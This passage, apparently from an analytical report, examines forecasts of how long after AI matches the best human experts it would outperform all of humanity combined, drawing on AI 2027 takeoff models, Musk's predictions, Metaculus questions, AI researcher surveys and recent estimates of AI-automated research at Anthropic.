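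AI 2027 has no milestone for an AI that matches the best experts in every field. SAR matches only the best AI researcher, so the expert bar probably falls between SAR and ASI, which are nine months apart at the median. The forecast therefore implies that superintelligence defined by a margin above the best experts arrives at most nine months after AI matches them. The timing is very uncertain, since the 80% interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of one year for the step from SAR to SIAR alone, three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure.

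The median takeoff is longer in the newer model, mainly because Kokotajlo and colleagues now think AI's research taste will improve more slowly. The model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. Very slow takeoffs are less likely than in the old model, because new chips keep progress going when software improvements run short.

In the simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when a superhuman coder arrives earlier. Among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below the old median, compared with 17% overall. Kokotajlo is not sure this pattern is right. He thinks that if takeoff came later, companies might have accumulated so much computing power that it would be extremely fast. A later TED-AI would also start with more copies, which would shorten the gap to humanity's total work.

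### How far above the best expert ASI is

Suppose the best expert in a field produces three times as much as the median professional, and ASI's lead over the best expert is twice the expert's lead over the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland measured gaps on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a gap means applying the same factor twice. ASI then produces 3 × 3 = 9 times as much as the best expert and 27 times as much as the median professional. On a linear scale, if the median produced 1 unit, the best expert would be 2 units ahead of the median and ASI would be 4 units ahead of the best expert. ASI would then produce 7 units to the expert's 3, only 2.3 times as much.

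The December model measures the gap in standard deviations of human skill. This matches the multiplying version if each standard deviation multiplies output by the same factor. A one-in-a-million person is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, so ASI would be about 14.25 above, a level that fewer than one person in 10^45 would reach. But this measure still compares the system with one person at a time.

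The ninefold margin depends on how much people differ in ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best researcher instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with a factor of about 3.25 coming from better choice of experiments. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but the answers give an idea of the range.

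The table shows how many ASI copies, working at human speed, would match 1 billion top experts at different ratios. The 1 billion is an illustrative figure for humanity's workforce. The copy counts come from the earlier formula N = H / q^(1/k), with the margin as the quality edge q. The exponent k again measures how much extra workers add, and at k = 1 doubling the workforce doubles its output.

| Best expert's output relative to the median | ASI's output relative to the best expert | Copies needed at k = 1 | Copies needed at k = 0.5 |
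|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 440 million | 200 million |
| 3 times | 9 times | 110 million | 12 million |
| 3.25 times | 10.6 times | 95 million | 9 million |
| 6.25 times | 39 times | 26 million | 660,000 |

A company that could afford only a thousand copies of a system nine times as productive as the best expert would have ASI by this definition, but those copies would do only a tiny fraction of the world's mental work. The ninefold advantage does reduce the number of copies needed to overtake humanity, by a factor of 9 in the simplest case and 81 at k = 0.5.

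### The copies in AI 2027

In *Compute Forecast*, another supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) estimated how many copies of its AI the scenario's leading company would run to do its own research. His quarterly averages rise from 300,000 copies in early 2027, each producing 230 tokens a second, to 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter. For the end of the year he expected about 1 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. They would use 6% of the company's computing power, or about 1% of the world's. Dean kept the share low because running more copies would leave fewer chips for experiments.

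A copy that thinks 50 times as fast doesn't necessarily do 50 times as much work. For the SAR stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second would equal 50,000 agents working 30 times as fast as the best humans. That equals the work of 1.5 million of the best humans, or 7.5 per copy. At the same ratio of four copies to one agent, Dean's 1 million copies would equal about 250,000 such agents.

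The next table compares this one company's AI research workforce with 1 billion top experts, assuming each ASI copy is nine times as good as the best expert. Values above 1 mean the AI workforce produces more. The values are calculated from figures in the two supplements, which don't include this comparison.

| k | 1 million copies, 50 times human speed | 250,000 agents, 30 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
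| 0.5 | 14 | 4.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

With strongly diminishing returns, a single company's researchers would already outproduce the billion experts. With no diminishing returns, they would produce 7% to 45% as much, but they would use only 1% of the world's chips. If all the other chips could run copies equally well, even the lowest estimate in the table would rise a hundredfold, to about seven times the experts' output. This is an overestimate because Dean assumed that the company would mostly run its copies on specialized chips that other companies might not have. Still, AI in this scenario could overtake humanity's total work by about the time it reaches ASI, if companies chose to use their computing power that way.

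The same figures give a rough estimate of the gap for total work. At the SAR stage, running 1.5 million expert-equivalents takes 5% of the leading company's 10 million H100-equivalents, or 500,000. Dean expected the world to have 60 to 80 million H100-equivalents by then, enough for around 200 million expert-equivalents if all of them ran copies. Growing from 200 million to 1 billion would take about eight months if the workforce grew tenfold a year, and less with the software progress that AI 2027 expects. As before, the gap would be shorter if AI matched the best experts in other fields later than the best AI researcher.

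The minimum number of copies in the TED-AI test gives a more cautious starting point. Suppose 50 million American jobs can be done remotely. TED-AI must be able to do 5 million of them on half of the country's AI computing power, so 10 million on all of it. If each job counts as one expert-equivalent, this matches the earlier illustrative case, where AI started at 10 million and took two years to match a billion experts at tenfold annual growth. After the nine months that Lifland's medians suggest for TED-AI to ASI, the workforce would have grown to 56 million. That is half the 110 million copies that a ninefold ASI needs at k = 1, and almost five times the 12 million it needs at k = 0.5. So AI might overtake humanity's total work a few months after reaching ASI if k = 1, or a few months before if k = 0.5.

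None of this shows when AI could solve a problem that all of humanity can't. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could far surpass the best people. They estimate that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at selecting experiments, and ASI is only partway to that limit.

### The 2026 updates

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI became about a year and a half earlier, which would bring the 2035 date Lifland gave AXRP to around 2033 or 2034. They also cut their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo lowered the task length at which he expects AC from three years to one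 year, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

These changes mostly affect when takeoff starts. The only changes to takeoff itself were minor adjustments to Kokotajlo's inputs, which made his predicted takeoff slightly faster. An earlier date for TED-AI doesn't by itself mean a shorter gap between TED-AI and ASI.

The AI Futures Project published another update on 16 August 2026. It added two ways of forecasting AC, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, and the dates became slightly earlier. It also changed the takeoff model to account for the time needed to train a new model with software improvements, which the company could previously use immediately. This change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

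Lifland also changed two inputs after seeing early results from an unpublished test of AI's research taste. He now expects taste to improve faster, which speeds up takeoff. He also raised the ratio between the best researcher's taste and the median researcher's from 3.7 to 4. This raises the bar for a superintelligent researcher, whose lead over the best person has to be that ratio squared. Its taste now has to be 16 times as good as the best person's instead of about 14.

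The group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A pause between TED-AI and ASI would delay ASI by the length of the pause. It might delay the humanity bar for total work by less, because companies could still add chips and run more copies of their expert-level model. By early October the group had published no further revision of its dates or takeoff forecasts.

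## What forecasters and surveys say about each milestone

The takeoff models don't date when AI overtakes all of humanity, and neither do most forecasts made without a model. Forecasting sites and surveys of AI researchers mostly cover the time from human-level AI to AI well above the best individual. Sam Altman's forecast for the end of 2028 concerns total intellectual capacity and includes no date for beating the top expert. The exception is Elon Musk, who has repeatedly given one date for AI smarter than any single person and a later one for AI smarter than everyone combined, so the time between them is a direct estimate of the gap.

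### Musk's pairs of dates

In March 2024, Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year" and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, according to Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024). *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported that a month later he put the first milestone around the end of 2025. That October, at a conference in Riyadh, he predicted AI that could do anything a human can do within a year or two. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that doing what all humans can do combined would take "probably three years from that point". Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025) gives his next pair of forecasts, from the All-In podcast in September 2025. The last row of the table is the Davos forecast that NDTV reported.

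| When Musk said it | AI beats any one human | AI beats all humans combined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 2025 | 2029 | about 4 years |
| October 2024 | late 2025 to late 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | about 3 years |
| September 2025 | 2026 | 2030 | about 4 years |
| January 2026 | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 | 3 to 5 years |

Musk predicted AI "smarter than any single human" for 2025, and he was wrong if the phrase means matching the best expert in every field. He had already moved the date to 2026 before 2025 was over, and four months later he allowed for 2027. Between March 2024 and January 2026 the date moved back by one to two years, so his forecasts kept placing AI that beats any individual one to two years away.

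Musk's second date slipped by about as much, which kept the gap at three to five years. He could still be right about the gap even though he misjudged when AI would beat the top expert. But his estimate of the gap is untested, and he gave no reasoning for it in these remarks.

Musk said in Riyadh that AI would get ten times better that year. If that means a tenfold increase in the total work AI can do, three years of such growth would multiply the AI workforce by a thousand. To match 8 billion people after three years, AI would have to start with the work of 8 million, which is close to the 7 million digital workers in Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI. Starting from a single copy, it would take almost ten years at the same rate. Musk's three-year estimate is therefore plausible if he meant total work and a developer can run millions of copies from the beginning. This calculation doesn't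 support his estimate if he meant solving problems that all of humanity can't.

Musk also had a financial interest in predicting early dates, because they help sell shares in AI companies. Fortune noted that his AI company, xAI, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion when he spoke in Riyadh.

### Two Metaculus questions that start from weak AGI

Metaculus is a website that combines people's forecasts of events. Two of its questions measure time from the arrival of "weakly general" AI, or weak AGI. Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine Asterisk, summarizes the requirements. The system has to pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. A typical college graduate could do all of this, so weak AGI is far below the expert bar.

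In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a user called casens (2021) asked how much time would pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. For this question, an AI is superintelligent if it can perform any task that humans could perform in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field. The tasks include professional sport, cooking, psychotherapy and science worthy of a 2021 Nobel Prize. The AI may build specialized helpers, such as a robot that only plays football, and has up to seven days to learn or invent a skill it lacks.

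Although this question uses the word "superintelligent", it sets a version of the expert bar and doesn't compare AI with people working together. It is stricter than the version used so far because it includes physical work, and looser because of the seven days. The forecast therefore covers time before the gap begins, and also part of the gap if robots take longer than software to match people. If robots lag far enough behind, AI could overtake humanity's total mental work before the question resolves.

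Matthew Barnett asked a similar question in 2020, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, whose end point is the first "superintelligent oracle". In writing on AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions and doesn't act in the world. Forecasters expect it sooner, probably because it needs no robots. The title doesn't specify whether the oracle must give better answers than the best expert or than all experts together, so the forecast can't be used as an estimate for either milestone.

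The table shows the median forecast in months, with the range that contains the middle half of the forecast in brackets.

| Date | Matching the best humans of 2021 at any task | Superintelligent oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 42.2 (12.1 to 142) | 19.7 (4.5 to 119) |
| First half and middle of 2025 | 29.9 (8.2 to 120) | 19.1 (5.0 to 98) |
| October 2025 | 32.8 (9.5 to 135) | 22.4 (5.0 to 159) |

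In October 2026, the median forecast of 357 people on Metaculus for matching the best humans was 28.1 months, a third less than two years earlier. The middle half of the forecast ran from 8.5 to 117 months. The forecast for the oracle, from a smaller group (240 people in October 2025), stayed close to 20 months through 2024 and 2025.

All of these ranges are very wide. The middle half of the latest forecast alone runs from under nine months to almost ten years. In mid-2025, Metaculus forecasters put a 12.1% chance on a wait of more than 50 years and a 1.2% chance on a wait of less than a day.

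### Why the two medians can't be subtracted

One October 2025 copy of the two Metaculus questions has medians of 32.6 and 22.4 months. As with Lifland's medians, the difference of about ten months can be a poor estimate of how long after the oracle an AI matching the best humans at everything would arrive, because the difference between two medians can be far from the median gap.

| Future | Oracle arrives after | AI matches the best humans after | Difference |
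|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 months | 9.5 months | 4.5 months |
| B | 22.4 months | 135 months | 112.6 months |
| C | 159 months | 32.6 months | −126.4 months |

The two medians are the actual ones, but the median difference is 4.5 months. If the AI that matches the best humans arrived after 32.6 months in A and 9.5 months in C, the medians would stay the same, but the median difference would be almost 28 months. To calculate the median difference, a forecaster would have to know how the two waiting times are related, and the separate questions don't provide that information.

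The order of the two events isn't certain either. In 2024, 149 Metaculus users gave a median probability of 77% to Haifisch's question *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* That leaves a 23% chance that the general system comes first or at the same time, or that no oracle ever arrives.

Adding medians can also produce contradictory dates. In October 2026, Metaculus had a median date of 3 September 2027 for weak AGI. Adding 28 months gives January 2030 for an AI that matches the best humans at every task. But the site's median date for its more demanding "general AI" was 8 November 2030, ten months later. Alexander describes general AI as a system that answers expert-level questions on any subject, passes programming interviews and assembles a Lego set. An AI that could match the best humans of 2021 at any task would easily meet that standard,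 so it can't arrive before general AI.

The mismatch was larger in October 2025, when the sum pointed to June 2030 and the median for general AI was June 2033. Part of it comes from the same long tail of late outcomes that pushed Lifland's median dates apart. The groups of forecasters also differ. By October 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast general AI, more than five times as many as had forecast the wait after weak AGI, and the smaller group may expect faster progress. The separate Metaculus medians can't be read as one consistent timetable.

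Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who compared Metaculus with a simple formula that predicts events from how often they happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on his scale across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, but by only 0.88 across the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions might have been harder, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions that have already resolved is a poor guide to forecasts of a wait of several years after an event that hasn't happened yet.

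### The missing question

None of the titles in Metaculus' list of questions about AGI mentions outperforming all of humanity. The list includes questions about the chance that a company will build the first AGI, the size of the human population five years later and the share of people then living in extreme poverty. The closest question is still casens' question, which compares AI only with the best individual humans.

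Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money, has markets on the speed of takeoff that don't require ASI to beat all of humanity either. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* pays out if an ASI appears within six months of the first AGI and AI causes major social, political or environmental change in the same period. Expert consensus decides whether a system is AGI. The rules don't define ASI and only list possible effects, such as fusion power or solutions to old mathematical problems. Traders put about 20% on this happening before 2030 and 84% on a later date or never. These prices add up to more than 100%, and the market is small, with about 1,700 units of play money traded.

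Another market concerns the time between two shifts in opinion. Manifold ran a monthly poll on whether weak AGI already existed, and planned a nearly identical one on weak superintelligence from September 2024. The market resolves to yes if no more than six months pass between the first month in which most respondents believe weak AGI exists and the first in which most believe weak superintelligence does. Neither poll defines its main term, except to specify that a weak system needn't be able to manipulate the physical world. A third of respondents already believed weak AGI existed when the market opened. A sudden change of opinion among Manifold's users could settle the market without any change in AI.

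To measure the gap, a question would have to ask the same people for a duration instead of two dates. Metaculus could start counting when an AI meets its existing definition of superintelligence, matching the best humans of 2021 at any task, and stop when AI does better on a fixed list of problems than all the people of 2021 working together for a year with the tools of 2021. Both milestones would use the same reference year, but the result would apply only to that baseline and deadline. Forecasters would still need to know whether rival companies' systems count together and whether solving the problems depends on total work or one brilliant idea.

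### Surveys on the time after human-level AI

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out the earliest well-known survey on how quickly human-level AI would lead to far more capable AI. They invited 549 people, drawn from participants in two AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field, and 170 replied. They posted the survey online again in 2025 under the title *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

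Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents to assume such AI will exist and to estimate the probability that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years after it arrives. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among the most cited authors, they were 5% and 50%.

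For the most cited authors, the even odds at 30 years make 30 years the median wait. The median for the whole group lies between two and 30 years. If waiting times followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 10% and 75% answers would put that median at about 12 years. This is only a rough estimate, because it treats the group's two median answers as if one person had given them.

The survey's twelve-year gap is several times longer than Musk's gap or the Metaculus forecast, but it covers a different period. It starts when AI matches a typical worker in most professions, well before the expert bar, and ends when AI surpasses humans by a margin. The survey also predates modern language models by years, so its respondents' 2013 views are weak evidence about the gap now.

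AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers similar questions since 2016, but with a higher starting point. That starting point is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is closer to the expert bar, though "human workers" doesn't specify the best ones, and "every task" includes physical ones. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked researchers for the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, and the median answer was 60%.

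They also estimated the chance that AI would dramatically speed up global technological progress, for example by a factor of ten, within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 80%. This estimate is more relevant than the first to the gap between beating the top expert and beating all of humanity, because a tenfold speedup from AI would require it to do far more research than all human researchers combined. Forethought assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 68%. On that assumption, a tenfold speedup takes more than 20 times as much research effort, and AI would supply almost all of it. Such an AI would have surpassed humanity as a whole in research, though not necessarily in other work.

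The median researcher thought AI was more likely to outproduce the world's researchers within 30 years of HLMI than to become vastly better than people at every profession. That fits the earlier argument that total work can be an easier test than quality, especially when the quality test covers every profession. The answers still allow for a much longer gap than the calculations based on copies, in which AI overtakes the world's researchers almost immediately. A 20% chance that AI hasn't sped up technology tenfold 30 years after HLMI means many respondents expected something to slow AI down, or thought machine intelligence might not matter as much in the laboratory.

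A newer survey allows a rough comparison of AGI and ASI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and ASI as AI considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. About 22% of the researchers thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, but only 5.9% thought ASI existed.

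At least 16% of respondents must therefore believe that AI has reached AGI but not ASI, so they don't think the transition is instantaneous. About a fifth expected ASI in six to ten years and about an eighth in more than 25, but the published answers don't include enough of the ASI forecasts to work out a median wait. The survey again uses a margin definition, and its sample of 103 people is small.

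### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation. It asked this after a series of questions about particular jobs, and described full automation as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. That is nearly the same event as HLMI, and it should come no later, since a machine that can do every task can also do every job. But the answers to the two questions were decades apart.

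| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 figures. AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the difference is so large, but the definitions and how the questions were asked probably contribute.

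The difference is smaller for early dates. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation of occupations by 2037, ten years later. The dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart. Respondents seem to agree more on how soon such AI could arrive if progress is fast than on what would happen otherwise.

Alexander thinks many respondents make up an answer on the spot. Many AI researchers spend their careers on computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about a date for human-level AI, so a small change in wording can change their answers a lot. He found the same problem in narrower questions. In 2016, some experts named 2020 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes. Others, asked how likely this was by 2026, also said 50%.

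Experts also have a mixed record at predicting dates. Alexander checked the 2016 survey's predictions for 32 specific abilities and found that, of those already settled, about as many were too early as too late. The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine abilities arrived before their median forecasts, eight of them outside their 90% confidence range, and none arrived late. The respondents even predicted future dates for some abilities that AI already had. For example, an AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 median forecast for that was 2027.

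He suspects that people often pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Charles Platt once observed that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. Musk's forecasts fit the same pattern with a shorter wait, because his first milestone has always been a year or two away. AI Impacts may have encouraged this habit by asking about a fixed period of 30 years after HLMI, since respondents could take that number as a sensible wait.

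The headline years also depend on analysts' decisions. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and both steps require judgment. In 2022, AI Impacts left the answers about occupations out of its headline year for HLMI, and acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that this biased the result.

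Survey results also depend on who responds. For the newest edition of its survey, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting methods, describes a possible bias in the other direction, since surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field.

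The median forecast for HLMI moved 17 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, and the latest answers were almost two years old when AI Impacts published them. But an earlier HLMI date is not evidence of a shorter gap, for the same reason that earlier dates in the AI Futures Project's updates weren't.

Wording is the larger problem for anyone estimating the gap from surveys. In the newest edition, forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same event differed by 56 years. That is about 14 times Musk's gap of four years and 24 times the Metaculus forecast of 28 months. If one group of researchers dated AI that beats the best expert and another dated AI that beats all of humanity, the difference between their answers could come entirely from how the questions were phrased. The order could even be reversed, as it was for tasks and occupations.

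## Whether a fast takeoff makes the choice of bar unimportant for dates

Writers who expect a fast takeoff often use one word for AI that beats the top expert and AI that beats all of humanity. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz applies "superintelligence" to a system that can fully automate AI research or do all digital tasks, which is close to the expert bar. Using one word would do little harm if AI overtook humanity a few weeks after it overtook the best expert, because one date would serve for both events.

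The argument that the choice of bar hardly matters runs like this:

1. Once AI passes the expert bar, it soon does most of the work of improving itself.
2. It then improves quickly, and keeps doing so until it passes the humanity bar.
3. AI therefore passes the two bars within months of each other.
4. Forecasts of when AI will pass the expert bar are uncertain by years.
5. Using one bar instead of the other therefore hardly changes a forecast date.

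Step 3, the claim that the gap is short in absolute terms, depends on steps 1 and 2. But the choice of bar can be unimportant for dates even if step 3 is false. A two-year gap isn't short, but adding two years to a forecast whose likely dates spread over three decades barely changes it. People who reject a fast takeoff can therefore still accept the conclusion, as long as they are unsure enough about when AI will reach the expert bar. This weaker version of the argument applies in more cases, but only while that uncertainty lasts.

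### Bostrom's equation and its critics

The first two steps come from Bostrom's equation. The effort that goes into improving AI (optimization power) has to rise as AI contributes to it, and the difficulty of finding improvements (recalcitrance) must not rise much.

*Superintelligence 6*, by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, breaks Bostrom's chapter into ten steps to see what it assumes. The step that matters most for the gap is the claim that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. If it did, AI could do all of its own research and still take years to get from the expert bar to the humanity bar.

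Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low when AI reaches human level, because such a system could read the whole internet or run on far more hardware. A commenter on Grace's post objected that developers would have used both long before then. That objection has held up well, since companies trained today's models on enormous amounts of online text and spent billions of dollars on chips while the models were still below the expert bar. Another participant answered that a system might suddenly become able to use resources that a weaker one couldn't, but this doesn't explain why the ability would appear suddenly.

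Grace also looked for evidence that extra effort speeds up progress. Government funding for renewable energy jumped around 1980, but she found surprisingly little sign of this in measures of the technology's progress. This is only one example, and she didn't investigate it further.

The economist Robin Hanson objects that a single project is unlikely to match the capacity of the rest of the world quickly. He has also asked why the explosion argument doesn't apply to other tools that help people make better tools, such as the software that computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart hoped would rapidly improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied that Engelbart's tools left the engineers' brains as they were, so little of each gain fed into the next, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms improves the part that does the thinking.

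Grace illustrates the disagreement with two imaginary projects, each a tenth as large as the world and growing equally fast at the start. One supplies all its own inputs, while the other relies mostly on the world's help and reaches its crossover only when it has grown as large as the world. The self-sufficient project takes off far sooner and more abruptly.

The effect of Hanson's objection on the gap depends on whether the humanity bar counts all AIs together. His objection could add years if one system must beat everyone else, including rival AIs, but if the bar pools all AIs, no single project has to pull ahead.

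### How much of its own improvement AI does now

Some measurements now exist of how close AI is to the crossover, although most come from AI companies. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

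According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had been at least 1.5 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it.

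These figures give a rough estimate of how far away the crossover is. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI supplies 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38% of current progress. The ends of the confidence interval give shares of 27% and 51%. The estimate leaves out whatever AI contributed before October 2025 and assumes that human and AI contributions add together. Still, it suggests that the crossover could come before AI reaches the expert bar, which would make step 1 true from the start of the gap.

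ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizing METR's report. He said that human researchers remain in control of the work and that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusions.

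The crossover also looks closer for software than for everything else. Anthropic's models may soon do most of the research behind their successors, but the company still depends on other firms for chips, electricity and buildings. Hanson's point about the rest of the world applies fully to those inputs.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

AI that contributes to its own improvement doesn't necessarily improve faster and faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

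return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better software

The return to research is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that a 1% improvement in software efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, or 6.5 points per unit of log efficiency. The product of the return to research, this 6.5, and the fractional rise in research effort per index point exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15%, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

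The middle number is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers almost no benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably far too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, which makes the product 0.56.

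If researchers make software 1% more efficient, the resulting AI adds another 0.56%, the AI after that adds 0.32%, and the additions shrink until the total reaches 2.3%. A loop this strong more than doubles the effect of human research and new chips, but it dies out without them.

METR's finding that progress is about twice as fast as before doesn't show that AI has entered a self-sustaining acceleration. In the same model, a loop of 0.56 would eventually make capability grow 2.3 times as fast as it would with no loop, and a loop of only 0.47 would be enough for a steady speed-up of 1.9. The finding doesn't rule one out either, because a stronger loop that started recently could also have reached 1.9 by now.

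In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure works the same way, that corresponds to a product of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up progress by 25% at most. He relied partly on the absence of any visible acceleration, two months before METR's data on unreleased models appeared. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His stronger arguments are that AI could still automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain demands exponentially more money and computing power.

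Anthropic staff who use its most capable internal model have since told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. This doubling meets the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues if the new model is less than about 4.5 index points ahead of the old one. But the same staff are making progress only 1.9 times as fast, so either they overestimate their productivity or something other than their own work limits the pace.

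All of these estimates concern AI that helps human researchers. The gap between the two bars starts later, after AI has matched the best people in every field, including AI research. AI can then replace the researchers, and whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research. This return is r in Davidson and Houlden's model, where the median was 1.2.

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, consider full automation of this kind. According to 董静's *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026), a Chinese news report on their paper, they cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research, based on historical data from three areas of AI. If returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year of today's progress would take about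 five weeks.

The paper doesn't calculate the gap this implies, but it can be estimated. In the earlier illustrative case, an AI workforce of 10 million expert-equivalents needed 3.3 years of progress at the recent pace to reach 1 billion. If the pace starts at today's level and rises steadily to ten times that over 18 months, the same progress takes about 14 months. That is longer than the few months that step 3 requires, even though the scenario is an intelligence explosion. Davidson's guess of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence, and Lifland's 30% chance of one year from automated coding to ASI, also easily allow gaps longer than a few months.

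InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the same paper, lists three things that could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to the paper: a hardware shortage, work that is hard to automate, and diminishing returns to research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by the economics blogger Noah Smith, cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

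### From better AI research to everything else

Step 2 also assumes that AI gets better at everything when it gets better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy but don't feed back into AI research. AI could improve quickly at software, mathematics and games, because a computer can check the results, and slowly at work that is harder to verify. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

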